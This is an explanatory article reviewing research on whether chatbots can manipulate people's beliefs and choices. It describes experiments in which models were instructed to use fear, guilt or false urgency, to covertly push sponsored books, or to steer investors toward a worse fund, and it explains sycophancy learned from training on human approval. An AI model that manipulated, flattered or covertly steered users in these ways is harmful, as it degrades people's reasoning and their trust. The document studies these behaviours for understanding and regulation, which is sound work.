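# Can an AI system manipulate human choices through persuasion and suggestion alone?

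## What does it mean for an AI to manipulate a choice?

AI manipulation is influence that an artificial intelligence system exerts over a person's beliefs or actions by bypassing or degrading the person's reasoning. These systems are mostly chatbots, programs that use a large language model to reply to text with text. A chatbot with no other powers can affect a person only through words. Salesmen, preachers, advertisers and friends mostly rely on words too, and philosophers and psychologists had argued over their methods for decades before chatbots existed. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act now prohibits certain manipulative AI techniques where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Google DeepMind published results on manipulation when it released its Gemini 3 Pro model, using methods from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues,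 2026).

### A question about two funds

Suppose a woman with $1,000 to invest asks a chatbot which of two funds to buy. One tracks the 500 largest companies in the world; it might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one. The other holds young companies in robotics, AI and space exploration, and might gain 25% or lose 25%. (The funds are fictitious. Akbulut and colleagues invented them for an experiment.)

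The chatbot could answer with arithmetic. If good and bad years come equally often, the big-company fund gains about 3% a year on average and the other gains roughly nothing. She can easily check the calculation, and she can reject the argument, perhaps because she thinks good years are more common than bad ones. This is rational persuasion, which means influencing people with facts and reasons they can examine and reject.

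The chatbot could favour the riskier fund without arguing for it. It could describe that fund first and at length, call it the exciting one, leave out its bad years, and give the other fund a single flat sentence. Steering a choice through what one mentions, recommends, praises or omits is suggestion. Some suggestion is unavoidable, since any answer has to mention one fund first, but that does not excuse all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) compares this to a man on a packed subway car, who is bound to bump into people but may not use the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

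If the chatbot tells her that the riskier fund has never had a losing year, it deceives her by giving her a false belief. It can also influence her without saying anything false. Say she mentioned earlier that her brother made a lot of money on technology shares, and the chatbot brings him up in every reply. What it says about him is true but has no bearing on the fund, and if it sways her, it does so by appealing to envy. Most people would call both this and the lie manipulation, which is why researchers commonly treat deception as one kind of manipulation.

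Coercion, unlike manipulation, leaves her reasoning intact but takes away any acceptable alternative. A chatbot with access to her private messages might threaten to send them to her employer unless she buys, and she would give in because she understands her position. A system that can only produce words usually has little to threaten with, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) described coercion by AI as still largely hypothetical.

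El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for everything in this list except the threat, meaning any communication aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour, whether by good reasons or bad. Others use the word only for the honest kind. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), for example, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon uses it to mean giving people reasons they can inspect. The broader definition is more convenient for reading experiments, because an experiment can show that people changed their minds without showing why.

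El-Sayed and colleagues give a working definition of manipulation in three parts. A chatbot's output is manipulative if it is likely to convince the user to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour; if it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and if this is likely to subvert or degrade the user's decision-making. The definition covers only the text and its probable effect. It leaves out what the system intended, and whether manipulation requires intention is disputed. They concede that manipulation is hard to separate from other persuasion in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence for exercise while also shaming the client about his body, and a chatbot's long reply can mix the two in the same way.

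### Hidden influence and faulty states of mind

Research on AI relies on two accounts of manipulation in particular, and they give different reasons why the example with the brother counts.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), hold that manipulation is hidden influence. In their example, a manager who wants her sales staff to work late can argue that summer evenings bring more customers, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire people. The threat is objectionable in a way the other two are not, but in all three cases the staff know how she is influencing them and could explain afterwards why they stayed. A manipulated person cannot give that explanation. He either does not notice the influence or does not understand how it works on him, so he cannot weigh it along with everything else. Manipulators usually exploit a known weakness in human decision-making, such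 as the tendency to draw different conclusions from the same information when it is presented differently. But hiddenness is the only necessary condition in *Online Manipulation*. Their other paper of that year, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes exploiting weaknesses in its definition of online manipulation.

The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses on the target's mental states. In his 1996 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters for the choice at hand, and emotions ought to fit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make their mental states fall short of these norms. The woman's envy of her brother is a poor guide to choosing a fund, and it draws her attention away from what matters for that choice. On this account, it makes no difference whether she has noticed what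 the chatbot is doing.

The accounts disagree about a pair of cases that Susser and colleagues devised as an argument against Noggle. In the first case, a man loves martinis but ought not to drink. His friends, who do not want to drink alone, parade the finest martinis in front of him until he takes one. On Noggle's account this is manipulation, because they have given him a desire for something he has reason to avoid. Susser and colleagues disagree, because the man saw exactly what his friends were doing, struggled with it and chose. In the second case, the man has already agreed that he should not spend the evening drinking, and he worries about his weight. Different friends, knowing this, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober without ever learning that they planned it. Susser and colleagues consider this clear manipulation. On Noggle's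 account it is hard to say what went wrong, since the man's beliefs are accurate and he made the decision he himself endorsed.

Both accounts have trouble with guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which people often call manipulative even though they aren't hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that such pressure is either irresistible, which makes it coercion, or resistible, in which case the target has simply acted on bad reasons. The reply is consistent, but it implies that a teenager who wears his parents down over a new phone is only persuading them badly, and most parents would not describe it that way. The same examples are difficult for Noggle because a parent who gives in may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. In his newer theory, the Mistake Account of 2025, he answers that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake.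 The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether this answer will convince people.

The disagreement has practical consequences for chatbots. A notice above the chat window might state that the assistant earns a commission on the riskier fund and will appeal to your feelings to sell it. If manipulation is hidden influence, an honest notice that the user reads and understands removes most of the problem. If manipulation is the production of faulty mental states, the notice helps only to the extent that it prevents them. Technical papers tend to combine the two views. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as "often" covert and adds the use of emotional and cognitive weaknesses to escape scrutiny. That description is sensible for building a detector, but it doesn't settle hard cases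 like the disclosed commission.

### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

Suppose the chatbot had dwelt on an uncle who lost everything in a crash, frightened the woman into the big-company fund, and she did well out of it. Something still seems to have gone wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm, which lies in how the chatbot treated her reasoning, whatever she chose. Outcome harm is the ordinary kind, where she ends up worse off, and it can result from entirely honest persuasion. In their example, one person persuades another, with good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal, and neither can know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

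Akbulut and colleagues hold that every case of manipulation involves process harm. On this view, manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act, even when something weightier, such as saving a life, counts in favour. The view is common, but the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is not even typically bad, since much everyday tact depends on it. The AI Act's prohibition depends on the outcome.

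The two harms are distinct, so a study can find one without the other, as Akbulut and colleagues did. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of talking people into or out of a public policy. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive. An AI judge searched the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views. People tended to change their views less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, so those tactics may even have backfired, but this is only a correlation. The percentages for tactics deserve some caution because the judge was right on about 95% of clear examples but on only 57% of a set made up largely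 of borderline ones.

The outcome measure is also limited because it records whether people changed their choices, not whether the change harmed them. In the fund task, the model argued for the risky fund with some participants and the stable fund with others, and a shift toward the fund it argued for counted the same either way. The researchers call this measure a proxy for harm. They had little alternative, since no ethics board would approve a study designed to seriously harm its participants.

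### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot can produce manipulative text without anyone having scripted it. Engineers first train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what text comes next. The model picks up grammar and facts this way, but also the habits of sales letters and propaganda. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify this imitation of human data as one way a system can learn manipulation that its designers never intended.

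Their other route is training on human approval. A raw predictor of text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, a stage called post-training. In a common method, people rate or compare answers, and the training shifts the model towards the kinds they preferred. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Accurate answers earn approval, but so do answers that tell people what they hope to hear, and raters cannot always tell the two apart. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If the woman mentions that she already prefers the riskier fund, a sycophantic chatbot praises her long-term thinking, which makes her own preference sound like advice. On Noggle's account, or something near it, her inflated confidence is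 a fault that the chatbot has produced. Susser and colleagues would have to ask who meant to hide what, because they require the hiding to be intentional.

Training is over by the time she types anything. What the model does in her conversation depends on the text in front of it, and she wrote only some of that. The operator, the company or person who deploys the model, supplies standing instructions called the system prompt, which users normally do not see. A bank could use it to have the chatbot explain both funds evenly, or favour the one with the higher fee. Her message, the user's prompt, comes after the system prompt, and the model generates its reply from both, along with the conversation so far. In the policy experiment, the model with 30.3% and the model with 8.8% differed only in their system prompts.

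### How researchers measure influence

Researchers use experiments to test whether a chatbot swayed people, because asking them is unreliable, especially if the influence is hidden. They randomly assign some participants to talk to the chatbot and others to a control group, which gets no persuasive conversation. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a later difference between them is due to the conversation.

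Suppose both groups start with an average support of 40 for some policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The group that talks to the chatbot finishes at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because 2 points of the change would have happened anyway. Differences between two percentages are calculated the same way. Researchers give them in percentage points to avoid confusion, because a rise from 40% to 50% is 10 percentage points but also a 25% increase. Simon compares a shift of 10 points on such a scale to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

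When the result is a yes or a no, studies often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of the control group switch funds, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If a third of the chatbot group switch, their odds are 0.5, and the odds ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.25, or 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The share who switched rose from 20% to 33% in this example, so a ratio of 2 does not mean that twice as many people switched. When the event is rare, a ratio of about 2 can describe a very small change, such as a rise from 1% to 2%.

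The measured effect of a conversation with an AI depends on what the control group does. In the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, the control group turned over information cards that were also slanted. If the study was steering someone towards the risky fund, their cards gave three arguments for it and three against the other fund. The odds ratios therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided cards, which is less than its whole effect. The choice of control can even reverse a finding. In the health experiments, where people chose between two invented supplements, the cards took the form of user reviews and worked unusually well. The model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than those cards did.

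In the same experiments, a "flip" means that someone crossed the midpoint of the scale in the direction the model was pushing. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 10 to 45 does not, so the number of flips is a poor measure of how far people moved.

Participants give up nothing by moving a slider to report their attitudes, so Akbulut and colleagues also asked them to act, for example by signing a petition or donating part of a small bonus. In the public policy experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who changed their views and the share who would sign, but made no significant difference to donations. In the health experiments, stated preferences changed, but there was no significant effect on either action. Finding out what a chatbot can get people to do therefore requires measuring their actions as well as their attitudes, though a decision about a dollar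 or two in an online study is very different from one about a pension.

The woman with $1,000 has more at stake than that, and her case leaves three questions open. The first is how much the influence changes what people believe and do, and for how long, when it is measured properly. The second is whether the chatbot's influence on her choice is limited by the fact that it may have no goals of its own. The third is whether she is protected by writing the prompts and being able to close the window whenever she likes.

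## How much can one conversation change what a person thinks and does?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared AI directly with human persuaders and found no difference in how persuasive they were. In December 2025, *Science* published experiments with nearly 77,000 people, in which a short chat with an AI moved political opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale. The two results are compatible, because the first compares AI with people and the second compares AI with no persuasion. But later evidence has cast doubt on the finding that AI and people are equally persuasive.

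Hölbling and colleagues combined the results of seven studies, with 17,422 participants, in a meta-analysis comparing how well AI and humans persuade people. Across twelve comparisons, the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero, with a plausible range from about -0.05 to 0.09. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. The results of the comparisons varied far more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular situation. The search for studies stopped in May 2025. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation. When the researchers analysed several such factors together, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, but they had only twelve data points and warn against relying on that result.

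An early version of one study in the pool did use live conversation and motivated human persuaders. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a human persuader or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after a warning that their partner's input might not be helpful. A random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right answer or the wrong one, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

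People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. With Claude arguing for the right answers they got 82.4%, and with Claude arguing for the wrong ones 55.1%. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. So Claude could lower people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, though they still rejected more than half of the wrong answers it argued for. They also became more wary as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed human persuaders. This lead shrank by about a point with each further question, nearly all of it because people followed Claude less often when it argued for wrong answers. Human persuaders saw no such decline. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that the researchers tested later, did significantly better than the humans only at arguing for wrong answers.

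Quiz questions have correct answers, and some participants will have known them. On most political questions a person has no such anchor.

### The Science study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study in *Science* led by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted about it with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, the average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by 6.1 points, and talking to the same model moved it almost 3 points more.

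Many people fear that models will become steadily more persuasive as they get larger, and that they will tailor their arguments to each listener. The researchers tested both possibilities, along with changes to the models' instructions and post-training.

| What the researchers changed | Effect without the change (pp) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
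| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

To pick replies, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one that the second model scored highest. This method made a small open model, which many people could run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Companies' own post-training also mattered. Two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but with different post-training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, which is more than the gain the researchers project from a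 hundredfold increase in computing power.

Personalisation did very little, adding no more than a point in any version. Some models received the participant's own explanation of their view, and some also learned from data on participants' age, gender, party and other characteristics.

Models were most persuasive when told to give people facts and evidence. Telling them to reframe the issue around the listener's moral values, or to use deep canvassing (a technique built on sympathetic listening), worked less well than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation, whether true or false. This number, the claim density, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between combinations of model, training and instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

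The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Another AI, whose fact-checking was validated against professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was told to use information and 78% otherwise. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so falsehoods don't seem to persuade better in themselves. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that accuracy falls because a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. The researchers estimate that a model using the most persuasive combination of all factors would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

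### Against debaters and canvassers

None of this showed whether a skilled person could have done as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them about one of ten British policy proposals, or, in the control group, with an AI that chatted about something neutral. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had.

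The researchers worked hard to find good human persuaders. They began with 132 laypeople from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and added 87 more who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament. They also recruited 56 elite debaters with experience of the world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand and practised on real participants, and they could win cash bonuses of £1,000. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically tried to persuade people in around 10,000 earlier conversations. The canvassers received the topics a week ahead and earned £140 an hour, plus a chance at prizes, while the people they were trying to persuade earned about £12 an hour.

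The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. They led laypeople by 8.2 points, canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6, or 6.0 counting only the experiment in which the debaters first took part. The AI systems moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments, while the canvassers moved it by 6.9 in the third. No individual human persuader outperformed the AI. In most of their conversations, the humans reported relying mainly on stories, values or open questions. These conversations went no better than the ones in which they relied on facts, so their choice of style doesn't explain why they lost.

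This result is stronger than the meta-analysis and supersedes it for live text conversation with recent models, but it has limits. The persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a doctor or an old friend might have done better. The conversations were also entirely typed. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, so a debater with a week's research in a file had to retype it. Human persuaders also couldn't type while they waited for a reply. These rules were reasonable, but they made slow typists slower, and speed turned out to matter a great deal.

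### Why the AI won

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. Over six turns, a typical length for these conversations, the AI would write nearly 1,800 words and a debater a little over 300.

To find out whether volume was the reason, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a second experiment. They gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool with which they could practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. They also restricted some of the AI systems so that the length and delay of their messages roughly matched the debaters'. The coached debaters still fell 4.1 points short of the unrestricted AI, which tied them with the restricted AI, at 4.2 points short.

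Under the restriction, the average number of checkable claims in an AI conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were, and of how much they had learned, fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI had understood them fell only about half as far, and they found it more humanlike. Across all thirteen human and AI groups in the first two experiments, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers could no longer detect any advantage for AI over humans.

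There is good evidence that volume matters, because the researchers imposed the restriction at random. The evidence that the number of claims causes the effect is weaker. Nobody varied the number of claims while holding length and speed fixed, so something else about long, fast messages could be responsible. All the AI systems in these three experiments were instructed to argue with information, so the results don't show how well an AI would do with another approach. Liu and colleagues had proposed that Claude's advantage in the quiz came partly from words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". That explanation fails here, because the AI systems used fewer such words than the humans did.

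Even if the number of claims is what persuades people, the data can't distinguish between three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The last of these is a mental shortcut, and a persuader who exploits it comes close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it.

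Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. People who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and inaccurate claims contributed as much as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned something. This makes it harder to call what happened rational persuasion, which depends on people being able to examine what they hear. Thirty-seven claims in a conversation of perhaps a quarter of an hour leave little time for that. People may end up better informed when the claims are true, but the experience of the conversation seems to give no sign of when they are false.

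### Signing and giving

The first three of these experiments measured opinions, not actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the models to persuade people without revealing this aim. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click a button, and they could give up at any point.

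In the first of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points over a control group that chatted about something unrelated. In the second, which tested eight strategies, the average increase was 19.7 points. Participants in the first experiment could also donate part of a bonus, and those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave away 4.9 percentage points more of it.

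Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect on donations in their public policy experiments. This may be partly because their control group read one-sided information cards, while the other study's control group got no persuasion. The subjects and the models' instructions also differed, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Conversations that changed people's opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. Across the fifteen combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, as in the *Science* study, but it was the worst of the eight strategies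 for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. The best strategy, with an effect of 23.7 points, let the model choose freely from all the techniques, including working out with people when and how they would act and asking them for increasingly large commitments.

Whose behaviour changed helps to explain this. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among people who had. Imagine someone who starts out fairly hostile to a petition on asylum seekers' right to work. A long list of facts might make him noticeably less hostile, yet he still has no wish to put his name to it. His neighbour has agreed with the petition for years and has never signed one. More facts can hardly change her opinion, but a partner who brings up the petition and asks her to sign it now may be all she needs. Political scientists call the first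 kind of change persuasion and the second mobilisation. (In the broad sense of the word that El-Sayed and colleagues use, both are persuasion.)

The lack of correlation is easy to overstate. It was found across versions of the conversation, so individuals who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for changes in opinion to predict. And the comparison of supporters with everyone else was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance. Still, these results are a serious reason for caution about the rest of the literature, most of which measures only opinions. The link between claim density and persuasion, in particular, was found by measuring opinions. In the petition experiments, the versions from which people reported learning the most showed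 no sign of producing more signatures than the others.

That left it uncertain whether the AI would also beat the canvassers at changing behaviour. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested both at fundraising, the canvassers' own line of work. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and had them ask participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent Anthropic model, made the same request of other participants. The researchers instructed it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves rather than about the problem in general.

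The canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus compared with a control group, and Claude by 21.3%, or about 7p and 21p per person. Some of the difference came from more people giving, but more came from donors giving larger amounts. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to helping them plan what to do, though perhaps only because people who had given more remembered the whole conversation more favourably.

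The result shows that AI's advantage can extend to behaviour, at least when people are giving away a few pence of money they have only just received. It is weaker evidence about the canvassers' usual work. In the study, they typed to anonymous strangers who could give at most £1, whereas AppcoUK's earlier campaigns raised about £36 per donor by other means.

### After the conversation

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained. In the September 2026 follow-up to the contests with experts, the researchers asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which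 was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Most of the change wears off, but it doesn't seem to wear off faster when an AI caused it. The share of the original effect that remained was at least as large for the AI as for the humans. A faster decline would have been plausible, because psychologists have found that opinions formed without much scrutiny tend not to last, and the AI's long, quick messages gave people little opportunity to argue back. The small remaining change is evidence that the original shifts were partly real, since people who had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep it up the following year. The researchers had not originally planned the follow-up, and only some participants responded, but the AI's lead over the humans remained after the researchers corrected for this.

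*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment, in which about fifty people rated moral judgements before and after talking to a chatbot. Their ratings had shifted further in the chatbot's direction after two weeks than immediately after the conversation. With so few people and such a short follow-up, this is weak evidence against the decline that the larger studies found over months.

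In the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later and again invited them to share it with Save the Children. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. That matters for a charity that wants regular donors, but the original donation still stands, as does a signature on a petition after the signer has lost interest. An influence meant to produce a single action needs to last only until the person acts, so how long it lasts matters most for beliefs and habits.

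### From an average to a person

These figures are averages over groups, so they don't translate directly to one person. In the newest experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants talked once to a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations on average. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would take a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 64% of it. The researchers estimate that the shift would have changed the balance of a yes-or-no vote on a specific proposal for $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points.

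That is a remarkably large shift for one conversation, and a different team found it in a different country. When a chatbot slipped the same arguments into people's ordinary chats over eight weeks, the shift was only a tenth as large, partly because the subject seldom came up. But a vote can change by 21 points while most people vote as they would have anyway. Similarly, if the conversations put nobody off signing the petitions, an increase of 19.7 points means that about one person in five signed because of the conversation. The other four either would have signed anyway or still refused.

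The experiments also don't suggest that a model can predict who the one in five will be and find the words that work on that person. If it could, information about the individual should have made the models in the *Science* study much more persuasive, but it added less than half a point. This is perhaps the best evidence against the idea that AI can already steer a chosen person at will. It isn't conclusive, because those models had only a few facts about each person and a short statement of their opinion, whereas a chatbot that someone has used every day for a year may have far more information.

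Campaigns and charities reach many people, so the average effect matters most to them, and the average effects in these experiments are large. But the experiments measured low-stakes decisions by people who were paid for their attention, and few people stay attentive for long unpaid. If a chatbot recommended the riskier fund to a thousand people like the woman with $1,000, it would probably persuade more of them than a leaflet would, most easily those who already liked the idea. The averages don't show whether she would be one of them, and none of the experiments asked anyone to risk that much money.

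## Can an AI's suggestions steer a choice without the person noticing?

People can usually tell when an AI is arguing with them about a policy they oppose, but they have less reason to be on guard when they ask it for help choosing a book. Advertising gives companies a motive to exploit this. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations, OpenAI began piloting adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, though the company has said that they will not alter the chatbot's replies.

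*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) described an early test in which an assistant built on GPT-4 asked shoppers what they liked and nudged them towards a particular product. Newer experiments have examined how much such steering affects choices, what it consists of and how many people notice it.

### Order and wording

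In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Some used an ordinary search page. Others chatted with one of five models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, which searched the catalogue and returned five books at a time. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so these were no better or worse than the others on average, and someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

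Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Way of promoting the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
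| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Order alone did little. The result for the search page was indistinguishable from chance, and putting sponsored books first in the chat did not do significantly better than the search page. Telling the model to persuade, with the same books in the same positions, added 34 percentage points. So about one reader in three took a sponsored book because of what the model wrote about it. The five models did not differ significantly. (Order may matter more for other goods. People will look down a list for a novel, but perhaps not for printer paper.)

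The researchers then looked at how the persuasive models had described the books. The models used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book and almost no others. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often, and wrote 67 more words about them on average. Other books more often got a caveat or a single flat sentence. The models rarely made claims that the catalogue contradicted, so a reader checking for false statements would have found few.

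Playing down the other books seems to have mattered most. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about the others or gave them only cursory descriptions, and both predicted choices better than personalisation did. This is a correlation, because the study didn't control which tactics the models used. A reader who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted the model to describe the others less favourably.

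Personalisation was the only form of promotion that clearly predicted choices, although it added very little in the *Science* study of political opinions. Readers who ask for a book usually say what they enjoy, and recommending one mostly involves linking it to those tastes.

Concealment cut the models' advantage over the neutral chat from 34 points to 14. Models told to avoid notice personalised less and were much less likely to dismiss the other books in a flat line, though they still wrote an average of 29 more words about a sponsored book than about another. The measured differences in tactics and language statistically account for over 90% of the gap between open and concealed persuasion. A model that treats the options more evenly is harder to catch, but it also persuades less. Even so, 14 points would be a large effect for an advert that hardly anyone recognises.

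If an AI steers people mostly through wording, a format that leaves little room for wording should help. *Just Ask for a Table* tested this on models whose operator had gently steered them towards sponsored products. A short request from the user for a table cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The test measured what models recommended, not what people chose, and a user has to suspect steering before asking for a table to avoid it.

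### Steering people to a worse option

There is no objective way to tell whether a reader who took the sponsored book chose wrongly. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a choice with a right answer. Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%.

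For someone who pays in 100 units at a time, the fund with the 9% fee leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91, or 89.2, and the 3% fund leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97, or 91.2. The market then multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so the 3% fund pays more whatever the market does. For someone who pays in 45 units, the figures are 39.1 and 37.8, so the 9% fund always pays more. The ranking switches at just under 67 units, regardless of the person's attitude to risk.

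Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors got advice from a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, or from a person who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund. A random draw decided which fund each adviser promoted.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
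| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay advisers | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutrally presented chatbot raised good choices by about 24 points when it promoted the better fund and lowered them by 29 when it promoted the worse one. When the researchers simply asked the same model which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so its bad advice was not due to a lack of ability.

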